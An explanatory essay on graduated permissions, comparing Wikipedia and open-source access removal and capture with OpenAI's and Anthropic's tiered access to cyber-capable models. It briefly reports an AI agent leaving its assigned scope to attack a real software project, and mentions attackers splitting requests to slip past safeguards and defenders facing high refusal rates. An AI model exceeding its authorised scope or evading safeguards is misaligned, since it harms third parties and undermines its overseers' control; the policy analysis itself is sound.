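Frequent checks can also get in the way of security work. One volunteer who repairs faulty code across hundreds of wikis found that fixing a problem on 200 of them would now take 200 logins, each with a password and a code from his phone. He abandoned a repair he had started. Others complained that the login expired after 15 minutes, sometimes before they could save their work. In April 2026 the Foundation was planning to release a smoother version, probably in May.

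### Delays, stages and speed limits

A delay helps only if somebody reviews the change during it. People noticed the March script because it was deleting pages and posting strange messages. If the change to the site-wide code had taken effect only after an hour's delay, it would have done no visible damage during that hour and might have gone unnoticed.

Staged release gets around this by letting a few people run the new version first. If site-wide code had reached only 1% of visitors at first, some of them would still have seen the vandalism, but far fewer privileged accounts would have been available to spread it. The xz backdoor got into Linux distributions' test versions, which served as such a stage, but never reached the stable versions. As with app updates, though, an attacker can keep the code harmless until everyone has it.

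Staged release would also be difficult to add to Wikipedia. As The Signpost explains, a page always uses the current version of every template it depends on, and those templates often depend on others. Editors can test a copy of one template, but they cannot test a change to the whole set without copying the entire site.

Rate limits are simpler, but they suit a different kind of abuse. A participant in the Phabricator discussion of other users' scripts reported that ordinary users can make up to 90 edits a minute, while administrators and staff have no limit. Another counted up to 35 edits a minute during the incident, so even the ordinary limit would not have slowed the script. If the limit were ten, 85 affected accounts could still make 850 edits a minute between them. Rate limits also don't help when a single edit to site-wide code reaches every visitor.

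A strict limit could even slow the clean-up of mass vandalism, because the volunteers who reverse it sometimes need to make more than one edit a second. One suggestion was to let them lift the limit briefly.

### More roles, slower work and routine approval

Each division of power creates another role, and someone has to decide who gets it and when they should lose it. Specialised roles also depend on a few people. In the discussion of the extra login, one technical volunteer warned that even the largest wikis have too few such volunteers to check every change. If only two people can approve a repair, a flaw can't be fixed while both are asleep.

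Requiring security equipment can also exclude people. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *All security-sensitive MediaWiki functionality should require elevated security*, one participant suggested that editors with advanced permissions could confirm sensitive actions with a fingerprint, and that the Foundation could buy a $150 keyboard for anyone without a fingerprint reader. Another replied that a highly skilled editor on the Russian Wikipedia lives on a disability pension of $160 a month. Cheaper methods exist, including free software. The Foundation expects to start with powerful staff accounts while it works out the problems.

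Constant requests for confirmation can also make people careless. A participant in the same discussion warned that users who often have to type their password become easier to trick with a fake login page. Using a fingerprint or a security key largely removes that danger and takes only a second. But a harmful script could still mislead users about why they are being asked to confirm, which the Foundation's manager thought would take more work to solve.

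## Removing permissions, and groups that capture the process

Narrow permissions limit the damage an account can do, but a platform also needs a way to take permissions back. If removal is difficult, people who abuse their power can keep it for years, but making removal easier also makes honest people more likely to lose their access through a mistake or a campaign against them. The English Wikipedia has several ways to remove an administrator.

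| Route | Who decides | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inactivity | Bureaucrats, applying a fixed rule | Removing people who have almost stopped editing |
| Emergency removal | A few arbitrators, or stewards, who are volunteers with powers on all Wikimedia sites | Stopping a stolen account or damage in progress |
| Arbitration | The Arbitration Committee | Judging misconduct |
| Recall | Editors, through a petition and then a vote | Testing whether an administrator still has the community's trust |
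| Foundation action | Staff of the Wikimedia Foundation | Dealing with threats and other serious cases |

### Inactivity and emergencies

The English Wikipedia removes administrator rights from users who have done nothing for a year or have made fewer than 100 edits in five years, because neglected accounts are a security risk. According to Wikipedia's table of desysoppings by month, 230 administrators lost the role in July 2011, when regular removals for inactivity began. That was more than in all the site's earlier years combined. Another 104 lost it in January 2023, when the five-year condition took effect.

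The five-year condition is easy to meet. In a 2022 discussion on Wikipedia's bureaucrats' noticeboard, one editor calculated that a rarely active colleague needed only about 45 more edits before the new year. The colleague had made 40 in the previous two weeks. Another participant advised the same person to catch up on policy changes since 2012, but an edit count doesn't show whether someone has done that.

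These removals need no hearing because they depend only on counting. People who return soon enough can usually get the role back without another vote. Emergency removal is also provisional. If an administrator's account starts deleting pages at random, arbitrators can suspend its powers before hearing the owner's explanation. The axios project had no such option in March 2026, when a maintainer saw the attack but had to wait for npm to act.

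### Dormant access in open-source projects

Many open-source projects never remove anyone for inactivity. RubyGems, the software for installing Ruby packages, shows how much unused access can build up. The packages come from RubyGems.org, a public site run by the non-profit Ruby Central. In September 2025, people acting for Ruby Central removed 15 developers from teams that controlled parts of the project. Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) lists the year each last contributed, and only one had been active recently. Of the other 14, none had contributed since 2022, four had stopped by 2016 and two had never contributed any code.

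Some of these teams could put new code on the live site. Members of another could use a control panel to change who owned a package or reset people's credentials. An attacker who stole one of these accounts could have harmed many Ruby users, and the account's owner might not have noticed for months.

Projects leave such access in place partly because developers see it as a reward they have earned. On RubyGems.org, someone who stops owning a package also loses its download count from their profile. For RubyGems maintainers, commit access had also been a step towards paid work, so losing it could threaten their income. Ruby Central suggests that platforms keep a record of owners' contributions after their access ends. This would make removal less insulting but would not replace lost income.

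### How long abusive administrators kept their role

Until 2024, the main way to remove an active Wikipedia administrator against their will was through the Arbitration Committee. Administrators had no fixed term, according to Wikipedia's administrators page in April 2024. Editors elect the committee's 15 members, who judge people's conduct rather than the content of articles. In a full case, editors submit evidence and the arbitrators vote on what happened and what to do about it. They can handle simpler cases by motion. One motion on the committee's noticeboard removed an administrator for "egregious misuse of an admin tool" and for failing to address the community's concerns in a reasonable time.

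Removal can take years. In 2025 the committee removed an administrator, Tinucherian, for breaking the rules on conflicts of interest and undisclosed paid editing. Smallbones and Soni (2025), in *Sysop Tinucherian removed and admonished by the ArbCom*, report that he had made an obscure declaration of a conflict of interest ten years earlier. He may not have been breaking the rules all that time, but some of the relevant information was public throughout. Wifione, who promoted a business school, also remained an administrator for several years after returning to the subject.

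One reason for delay is that administrators may be reluctant to act against one another. The committee removed two long-serving administrators in February 2020. *Two prominent administrators removed* (Bri, 2020) reports that an arbitrator in one of the cases spoke of a need to dispel a "blue wall of silence", a phrase for police officers protecting their colleagues. Ordinary editors also have to spend hours collecting evidence against someone who has the power to block them.

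These are individual cases, and they can't show how long removal usually takes. They also leave out abusive administrators whom nobody has caught.

Arbitrators can also misuse their positions. One resigned in 2018 after colleagues confronted him with accusations that he had abused the CheckUser tool, according to The Signpost. When the committee removed a member for cause in 2023, editors could not remember an earlier example. Frequent elections offer some protection (nine of the 15 seats were due to be filled in December 2025), but only if voters find out about the misconduct.

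### Recall by petition

Some Wikipedia administrators used to promise to step down if enough editors asked, but they could set their own conditions and change their minds. The list of past recall requests includes one administrator who hadn't decided on his conditions when an editor asked about them. Another withdrew from the scheme during a dispute in December 2007, although he later agreed to take part.

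In 2024 editors made recall compulsory, drawing on a procedure from the German Wikipedia. Wikipedia's 2024 requests for adminship review records only a "rough consensus" for the idea, and editors then spent months settling the details. Under the August 2025 version of Wikipedia's administrator recall page, any editor with extended confirmed status can start a petition. If 25 such editors sign within 30 days, the administrator has another 30 days to request adminship again or stand in an election. Administrators are exempt from petitions for a year after they win the role and for six months after a petition against them fails.

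An administrator who makes a new request keeps the role with 60% support, and bureaucrats decide cases between 50% and 60%. The threshold is lower than for new candidates, as it is in elections. This makes sense because administrators make enemies by blocking people and deleting their articles.

Recall petitions have moved at very different speeds. One against the administrator Bbb23 opened and passed on 6 June 2025, while one against Night Gyr took 20 days that July. The Signpost reported that Ergo Sum lost the role in September after a successful petition. An editor quoted in The Signpost in December 2024 found it hard to imagine anyone regaining the community's support after a petition had passed. An administrator who had been through recall disagreed, saying he would have had a better chance if his petition had only just reached 25 signatures on the last day.

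In 2025, the first full year of recall, 48 administrators lost or gave up the role for any reason, the lowest total since 2010. The total might be low because fewer administrators are left, and it doesn't show whether the threat of recall has improved anyone's behaviour.

The petition stage is fairly cheap to manipulate. At the earlier estimate of $333 per extended confirmed account, 25 accounts would cost about $8,300, or $125 if a language model made the edits. A false petition can't remove anyone by itself, because a much larger group votes afterwards. But it could drive out an administrator who would rather resign than spend a week under public criticism.

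### The dispute over RubyGems

Most of the RubyGems developers who lost access in September 2025 had been inactive for years, and the dispute was about the small group still working on the project. Ruby Central wanted to end André Arko's and Samuel Giddins's access to the live site. Arko had resigned from an advisory role in June but was still paid to be on call, and Giddins had left his full-time job at Ruby Central. Both wanted to continue as maintainers of the open-source code. They were also developing rv, a tool that could one day replace RubyGems and its companion program, Bundler.

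The same GitHub account controlled the open-source code and parts of the live site. On 10 September a maintainer acting for Ruby Central reduced the access of Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde. After protests, Ruby Central had it restored six days later. On 18 September its director of open source, Marty Haught, removed four people from the top level of the account.

Ruby Central has since admitted that this went further than it intended. Haught didn't know that removing people at that level would also end all their other access. GitHub could not reverse the action, so each person would have had to accept a new invitation. One of the four, David Rodríguez, had made more changes to Bundler than anyone else, and Ruby Central had not meant to demote him. He declined to return. Another maintainer, Josef Šimánek, still had his access but gave it up in protest.

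Ellen Dash, one of the maintainers who lost access, called the removal "a hostile takeover". Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, found no indication that the maintainers had ever agreed to give Ruby Central authority over the code. Ruby Central's merger agreement with the group that had funded the work did not transfer control of the projects. Arko argued that Ruby Central could have made its own copy of the code and controlled that instead.

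The maintainers also suspected that a sponsor had demanded Arko's removal. Arko said he had been told this directly, and a Ruby Central board member wrote that there was a deadline to introduce controls or lose funding. Ruby Central denied that sponsors had directed its actions or made funding conditional on those actions. A former employee of Shopify, the suspected sponsor, doubted the story after speaking to two former colleagues.

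Ruby Central mainly argued that it was responsible for the site's security and had to be able to control who could change the site. It was also worried about Arko's offer in August to have his consultancy provide free backup on-call cover in return for the site's access logs, which included users' network addresses. Ruby Central believed that this crossed ethical and legal lines. Arko replied that he wanted only information about companies, not individuals.

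Internal messages quoted in Ruby Central's report show that by 26 August Haught was already planning to remove Arko, before the September conference at which critics believe a sponsor applied pressure. This weakens the claim that pressure at the conference caused the decision, but it doesn't rule out earlier pressure. The report's author joined Ruby Central after the removals and interviewed many of the people involved, but he was writing for one side of the dispute.

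While Rodríguez lost access by mistake, Arko kept some that Ruby Central meant to remove. Staff withdrew his personal credentials but forgot to change a shared password that gave complete control of the site's servers. According to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event*, someone used it on 19 September to set a new password and reduce other people's access. Ruby Central regained control more than 11 days later, after Arko emailed to say he still had access. It found no evidence of harm to users or their data. Arko has said he acted to defend a service that Ruby Central was paying him to support.

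Ruby Central had a good claim to control the live site but a much weaker claim to the code. If the site and the code had used separate permissions, it could have removed people's access to the site and let them keep maintaining the code. In October 2025, the team that develops the Ruby language took over the code (LWN, 2025). Several former maintainers started a rival service, gem.coop.

### Bans, new identities and mistaken terminations

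Removing a permission deters people only if replacing it takes more effort than the abuse was worth. Where people can easily create new names, as in Friedman and Resnick's model, a banned newcomer loses almost nothing. A banned administrator loses much more, although a patient person can regain even that standing. In 2009 an arbitrator using the name Sam Blacketer resigned after the committee learned that he had hidden an earlier account when he sought the position.

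Wikipedia's editors usually investigate suspected sockpuppets without warning the suspect. According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, they don't have to notify the people they accuse and in most cases shouldn't. Secrecy makes it harder for suspects to hide evidence, but an innocent person may not get to explain a coincidence before an administrator blocks their account.

App stores face the same problem when they link accounts that share a payment card or a device. In October 2016 Apple closed the account of Bogdan Popescu, who made Dash, a popular reference tool for programmers, over fraudulent reviews. Apple had linked him to a second account involved in the fraud, but the link could not show who had written the reviews. Popescu said he had helped a relative set up that account, using his own card and some of his old equipment, and that he knew nothing about the reviews.

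Other mistakes are easier to recognise. In January 2021 Google removed the chat app Element from its store because of abusive messages on the network the app connects to. Google restored it about a day later and apologised. Element was well known and its removal quickly attracted publicity, which a student with a few hundred users could not count on.

Both companies let developers appeal, but their own staff decide the result. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also entitles developers to an explanation and lets them take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions are not binding. Appeals matter because even a low error rate affects many people. Apple closed 146,000 developer accounts in 2024, so a 1% error rate would mean about 1,460 wrongful closures.

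### How a group takes control of a wiki

Appeals and petitions depend on the people who judge them being reasonably independent. Capture occurs when a group pursuing its own ends controls a platform's decisions about promotion and removal. The group can then promote its friends, block its critics and reject complaints about both.

A group can start capturing the process well before it has a majority. Suppose a small wiki has 100 active voters and new administrators need 70% support. A united group of 40 can block any candidate. To promote its own candidates when everyone else opposes them, it has to reduce the number of other voters from 60 to 17. If its members include administrators, they can block some opponents and make editing so unpleasant that others leave. The group can also use sockpuppets to cast extra votes.

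A group captured the process on the Croatian Wikipedia. In 2013 Croatian newspapers reported that the site's articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The education minister advised students to use other sources, yet the group stayed in charge for years. In late 2020 volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects voted to ban one of the group's leading administrators from every Wikimedia site.

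An outside expert's assessment, published by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021, concluded that a group of administrators had held undue control from at least 2011 to 2020, deliberately distorted articles and abused their powers against people who objected. Critics had identified the problem about seven years before the ban but could not win a vote on a site the group controlled.

### The Chinese and Arabic cases

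In September 2021, the Foundation intervened directly in the Chinese Wikipedia. It banned seven mainland Chinese users from all its sites and removed administrator rights from twelve others, including four of the ten most active administrators. The bans and removals followed an investigation into Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group the Foundation did not officially recognise.

The Foundation said editors had tried to manipulate articles and the election of administrators, and that some users had suffered physical harm. Hong Kong Free Press had reported two months earlier that several members of the group threatened to report Hong Kong editors to the national security police. Some observers suspected that the Chinese state was behind the group, but nobody has proved this, and the Foundation said it was not accusing the government. The group rejected the measures as baseless in an open letter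 titled "Cast Away Illusions, Prepare for Struggle". Some of its members later built their own encyclopedia for readers in mainland China. Editors in Taiwan thought the Foundation should have acted sooner.

In December 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation banned 16 editors of the Arabic and Persian Wikipedias, including seven administrators of the Arabic one. After investigating for most of the year, it said that they had "close ties to external parties" and had coordinated their edits to help those parties. Democracy for the Arab World Now, a human rights organisation, alleged that the Saudi government had infiltrated the site. It also pointed out that Saudi Arabia had imprisoned two former administrators, and that a court had raised one of their sentences to 32 years. The Foundation had found no evidence of government infiltration and thought it unlikely.

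Arabic-speaking editors were outraged and asked for a more open process in which the community would hold its own members to account. The Foundation did not publish its evidence, so editors could not check whether the bans were justified. It may have had good reason, since the evidence could identify witnesses in countries that imprison editors, but secrecy also protects investigators who make mistakes.

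The Foundation has continued to intervene, banning six administrators and highly active editors of the Serbian Wikipedia on 30 March 2026 after complaints of political bias (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*).

### The ban on Fram

An outside authority can break a group's control because the group can't block it or vote it out. For the same reason, local editors have little protection if the authority is wrong. In June 2019 the Wikimedia Foundation banned Fram, an English Wikipedia administrator, from the site for a year. It said it was responding to complaints about his conduct, but it would not share the evidence with the community and allowed no appeal.

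Many editors objected that the Foundation had bypassed the Arbitration Committee. Some administrators reversed the ban, and others resigned in protest. The site lost 29 administrators that month, compared with an average of six a month the year before. The Foundation then agreed to let the committee review the case.

*Post-Framgate wrap-up* (Bri, 2019) reports that in September the committee cancelled the ban but upheld the removal of Fram's administrator role. The elected arbitrators agreed with the Foundation that Fram's conduct as an administrator was a problem, but did not think it justified a ban. They also planned a public discussion of how to handle harassment and private complaints, since people may not report harassment if they have to do so in public.

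Mistakes in outside intervention are hardest to correct on the wikis that most need intervention. The English Wikipedia could force a review because it had a functioning committee and hundreds of administrators whose work the Foundation needed. A captured wiki has no independent committee to check the Foundation's work, and its administrators may be the people under investigation.

Wikimedia has since created an elected committee, the U4C, to deal with large disputes, particularly on smaller wikis. It could give editors someone to turn to who is neither a local administrator nor a Foundation employee. But the committee has had difficulty finding members. The Signpost reported that only one of 18 candidates in a 2024 election won the required 60% support, which gave the 16-seat committee just enough members to start work.

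## How AI developers grade access to hazardous capabilities

An AI developer's staff decide who gets access to its models, so a group of users can't take over the process as one did on the Croatian Wikipedia. The developer can also cut off an account immediately, because people use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. The developer has a harder time telling which requests are dangerous.

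### One request, two purposes

A programmer who wants to repair a product before release might ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this request to show why intentions are hard to judge, since someone planning a break-in could word it the same way. Like attackers, security staff often write exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw, but they do so to check that a repair worked. In biology, a question about how a virus escapes immunity could come from someone updating a vaccine or from someone hoping to defeat one.

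Asking users to explain their requests helps only a little, because they can easily lie. An attacker can also split a project into small requests that each seem harmless. A person's identity and work history are harder to fake, so developers have started to judge the user as well as the request.

Without that information, a developer has to treat everyone alike. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as for help stealing passwords, and uses separate programs called classifiers to look for signs of an attack. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Such safeguards also stop honest people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

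### From structured access to differential access

Shevlane (2022) proposed in *Structured Access* that developers keep a model's files private and let people use the model through a controlled service. A developer that publishes the files can't take them back or stop users from removing the safeguards. If it runs the model as a service, it can set different limits for different people and change them later.

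*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to cybersecurity and called it "differential access". Developers would promote access to the least risky capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access by default to the most dangerous. Even in the strictest case, any access would go to defenders first, so that they could prepare before attackers obtained similar capabilities.

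In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both set up programmes of this kind. At first, OpenAI wanted to verify large numbers of defenders, while Anthropic gave its strongest model to a few dozen organisations.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Vetted users would get fewer refusals, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote in April that individuals could prove their identity with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed.

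That month OpenAI added more tiers and a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI first gave the new model to a smaller group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

By May OpenAI offered three levels of access: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with relaxed safeguards for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests. In one of OpenAI's published examples of how the answers differed, a user asked for a demonstration of an attack on a publicly known flaw in web software. On an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refused, or offered safer help such as a program to check whether the flawed version was installed. For a vetted user, it wrote the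 attack and a deliberately vulnerable program to test it on.

The next request was to try the attack on a live website. This time GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted user and suggested a safer check. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to carry out the attack and tried it on a local test system.

Nothing in the request showed that the user owned the website. OpenAI's vetting had established who the user was, but the company relied largely on the user's word that they had permission to attack a particular site. It acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they were authorised to do so.

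Honest users can also lose control of a model, as AISI did in July when an agent attacked a real software project. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This should help against an agent that leaves its assigned scope, but a dishonest researcher can still set a scope that includes targets they aren't authorized to attack.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

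In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers above ordinary access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work, such as investigating break-ins and checking fixes. Red adds specialised models for people who develop exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red access, completed 95.0%.

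Blue access removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself had learned to refuse them. OpenAI had to train a separate model to change that. The test covered only advanced work, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. It also measured only whether a model answered, not how well OpenAI chooses who gets access.

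OpenAI has since become stricter with its most capable models. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The table shows the arrangements OpenAI listed at the end of November 2026.

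| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception for Blue users in organisations that have Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
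| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, but only with separate approval |

A Blue user therefore gets extra help from GPT-6 Sol but the same treatment as everyone else from GPT-6.2 Sol. An extended confirmed editor on Wikipedia can keep using the same permissions for years, whereas a Daybreak user may have to qualify for a higher tier to get similar treatment from the next model.

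The separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber reflects how much the model can do. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them new. The total of 948 was more than five times the number exploited in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

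### How people get into Daybreak

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid account and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key; a passkey stored in software isn't enough. In August OpenAI said it would require the keys from 1 September, but it later gave existing users until 1 October.

Persona runs a business check on organisations, and OpenAI then reviews whether they are suitable. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations with Red access must also make staff log in through a central company system. By default, programs can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

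Even after approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular people or projects. People who use OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, through a ChatGPT login must also switch them on before making a request. This switch keeps an employee's routine work under the normal safeguards, though someone who takes over the account may be able to turn it on. Some Wikipedia volunteers wanted a similar switch for editing site-wide code.

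### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a general release. Axios put the number of organisations at about 40, and later reports put it at about 50.

In June Anthropic added about 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* describes participants from more than 15 countries in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that participants had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. Existing partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical.

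Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted defenders. In August it promised to add more powerful models to the program (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). It also let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, Claude Security.

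On 6 October Anthropic divided the verification programme into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) describes the change as a merger of the programme with Glasswing.

### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, analysing malicious software and confirming that flaws are real. It is open to organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and by default it allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access allows up to 25 and covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for this tier, because Defense Access is enough for most of its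 security work.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the evidence applicants need for each tier. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also show that the company takes security seriously, for instance through a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. It also needs professional qualifications, published work or a redacted report from an earlier test.

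A firm that tests other companies' systems can qualify with one strong credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, so a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

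Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Organisations must also attest to certain security measures. Defense Access requires them to use a second login step and replace access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys. Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login, along with background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds central login and managed devices with malware protection.

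Anthropic can enforce some of its limits automatically. For example, if an organisation using the developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic has to rely largely on the organisation's word that it carried out background checks.

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people may review it. Some organisations are exempt from retention when they use the programme internally. The exemption protects confidential information, such as a list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's systems, but leaves Anthropic with less data to investigate if something goes wrong.

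Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An organisation that qualifies for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic considers its application for a higher one.

The rules ban some activities at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove anyone who uses the programme to serve customers without separate approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the rules don't offer an appeal to anyone outside the company.

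### The two programmes compared

The table compares the two programmes using the five parts of a graduated permission system.

| Part | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Identity or business checks, intended use and security capabilities | Identity or business checks and a description of the work, plus professional credentials and records for higher tiers |
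| Decision | OpenAI, after Persona's business check for organisations | Anthropic, together with the US government for Specialized Access |
| Permissions | Fewer refusals on some general models with Blue, and on more models with Red, which also opens specialised ones | Wider permitted uses of the same models at each tier, with user limits on the upper two |
| Monitoring | Monitoring for misuse, with no automatic exemption from data retention | Required data retention with some exemptions, automated flags and human review |
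| Removal | Individuals must meet new security requirements to keep access | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access for policy violations, or remove members who serve customers without approval |

Both companies base entry mostly on credentials and records from outside the programme. Anthropic accepts some evidence of good work done elsewhere, such as a credit for reporting a flaw. Neither company's rules require a period of good conduct in a lower tier before promotion. A testing firm can apply for Red Team Access as a new customer, whereas Kubernetes expects a reviewer to spend months as a member first.

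This is reasonable because a company under attack can't wait two years for permission to investigate. But developers can observe how members use the models, which might be more informative than a certificate from several years ago. Anthropic's published rules list conduct inside the programme as a reason to restrict access, but not as a reason to expand it.

### Google's programme and access for biology

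Through its Fairwind Program, Google has also begun to let vetted defenders use Gemini 4 Argon, one of its most advanced models, without the cybersecurity safeguards, Shao reports. Google had previously emphasised a cheap, lightweight model that could scan large amounts of code repeatedly.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program expands access for cybersecurity work but not for biology. The biology safeguards stay in place at every tier, so even a team with permission to test power grids gets no extra help with biological viruses.

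Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to the public with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

Some of the evidence that supports a request for access in cybersecurity has no close equivalent in biology. A testing firm can show that a bank authorized it to attack the bank's computers, but a virus has no owner who could authorize research on it, so a developer would have to rely more on a researcher's employer, laboratory and safety approvals. Mistakes could also be harder to correct in biology, since a software company can sometimes release a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

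### The government's part

Besides reviewing Specialized Access applications with Anthropic, the US government has intervened in the release of whole models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

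For customers, the withdrawal resembled Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate, which disabled harmless apps along with the one that broke the rules. A good record does not protect a user's access when a government cuts off the whole model.

An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but according to Lawfare's analysis, the result works like a licensing system. If so, developers and their customers need to know what the government is looking for. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

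OpenAI has a separate Daybreak application for governments, although in April it was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies. According to Techzine, the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had joined Glasswing.

### Many verified users or a short list of partners

OpenAI's main argument for broad access is that defence depends on many organisations. An attacker can choose the weakest target, which may be a small water company or an unpaid maintainer such as xz's Lasse Collin. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who have earned more trust.

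OpenAI also expects other developers to release similar models soon, including models that anyone can download. If they do, withholding its own model from honest defenders will have delayed their work without stopping attackers for long.

Anthropic's argument for a short list, as *Expanding Project Glasswing* explained in June, was that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. Such safeguards have to stop attackers without blocking defenders, which is difficult when both make the same requests.

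A short list also leaves fewer ways for access to reach the wrong person. Suppose each participant has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 5% with 50 participants, 18% with 200, and 95% with 3,000. The real chances would differ, because a large company with many users may be easier to break into than one researcher with a hardware key. But a programme with thousands of members has to plan for some failures.

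Giving access to only a short list of people can still benefit everyone else. If the makers of a popular browser find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Others benefit only if the makers can fix flaws fast enough. In October, when it launched a wider effort to protect essential systems, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

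O’Shei (2026) accepts in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricting a model gives major companies a useful head start, but objects that independent maintainers lack the budgets to benefit directly. Large companies depend on those maintainers' software, so a programme that excludes the maintainers also leaves its own members exposed.

AI developers can help open-source maintainers without giving them access to the model. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers receive the findings without having to pass a review for access to Mythos. But someone still has to check each finding and repair the code, and many maintainers are already overworked. OpenAI gives selected maintainers credits and access to a tool that also proposes repairs.

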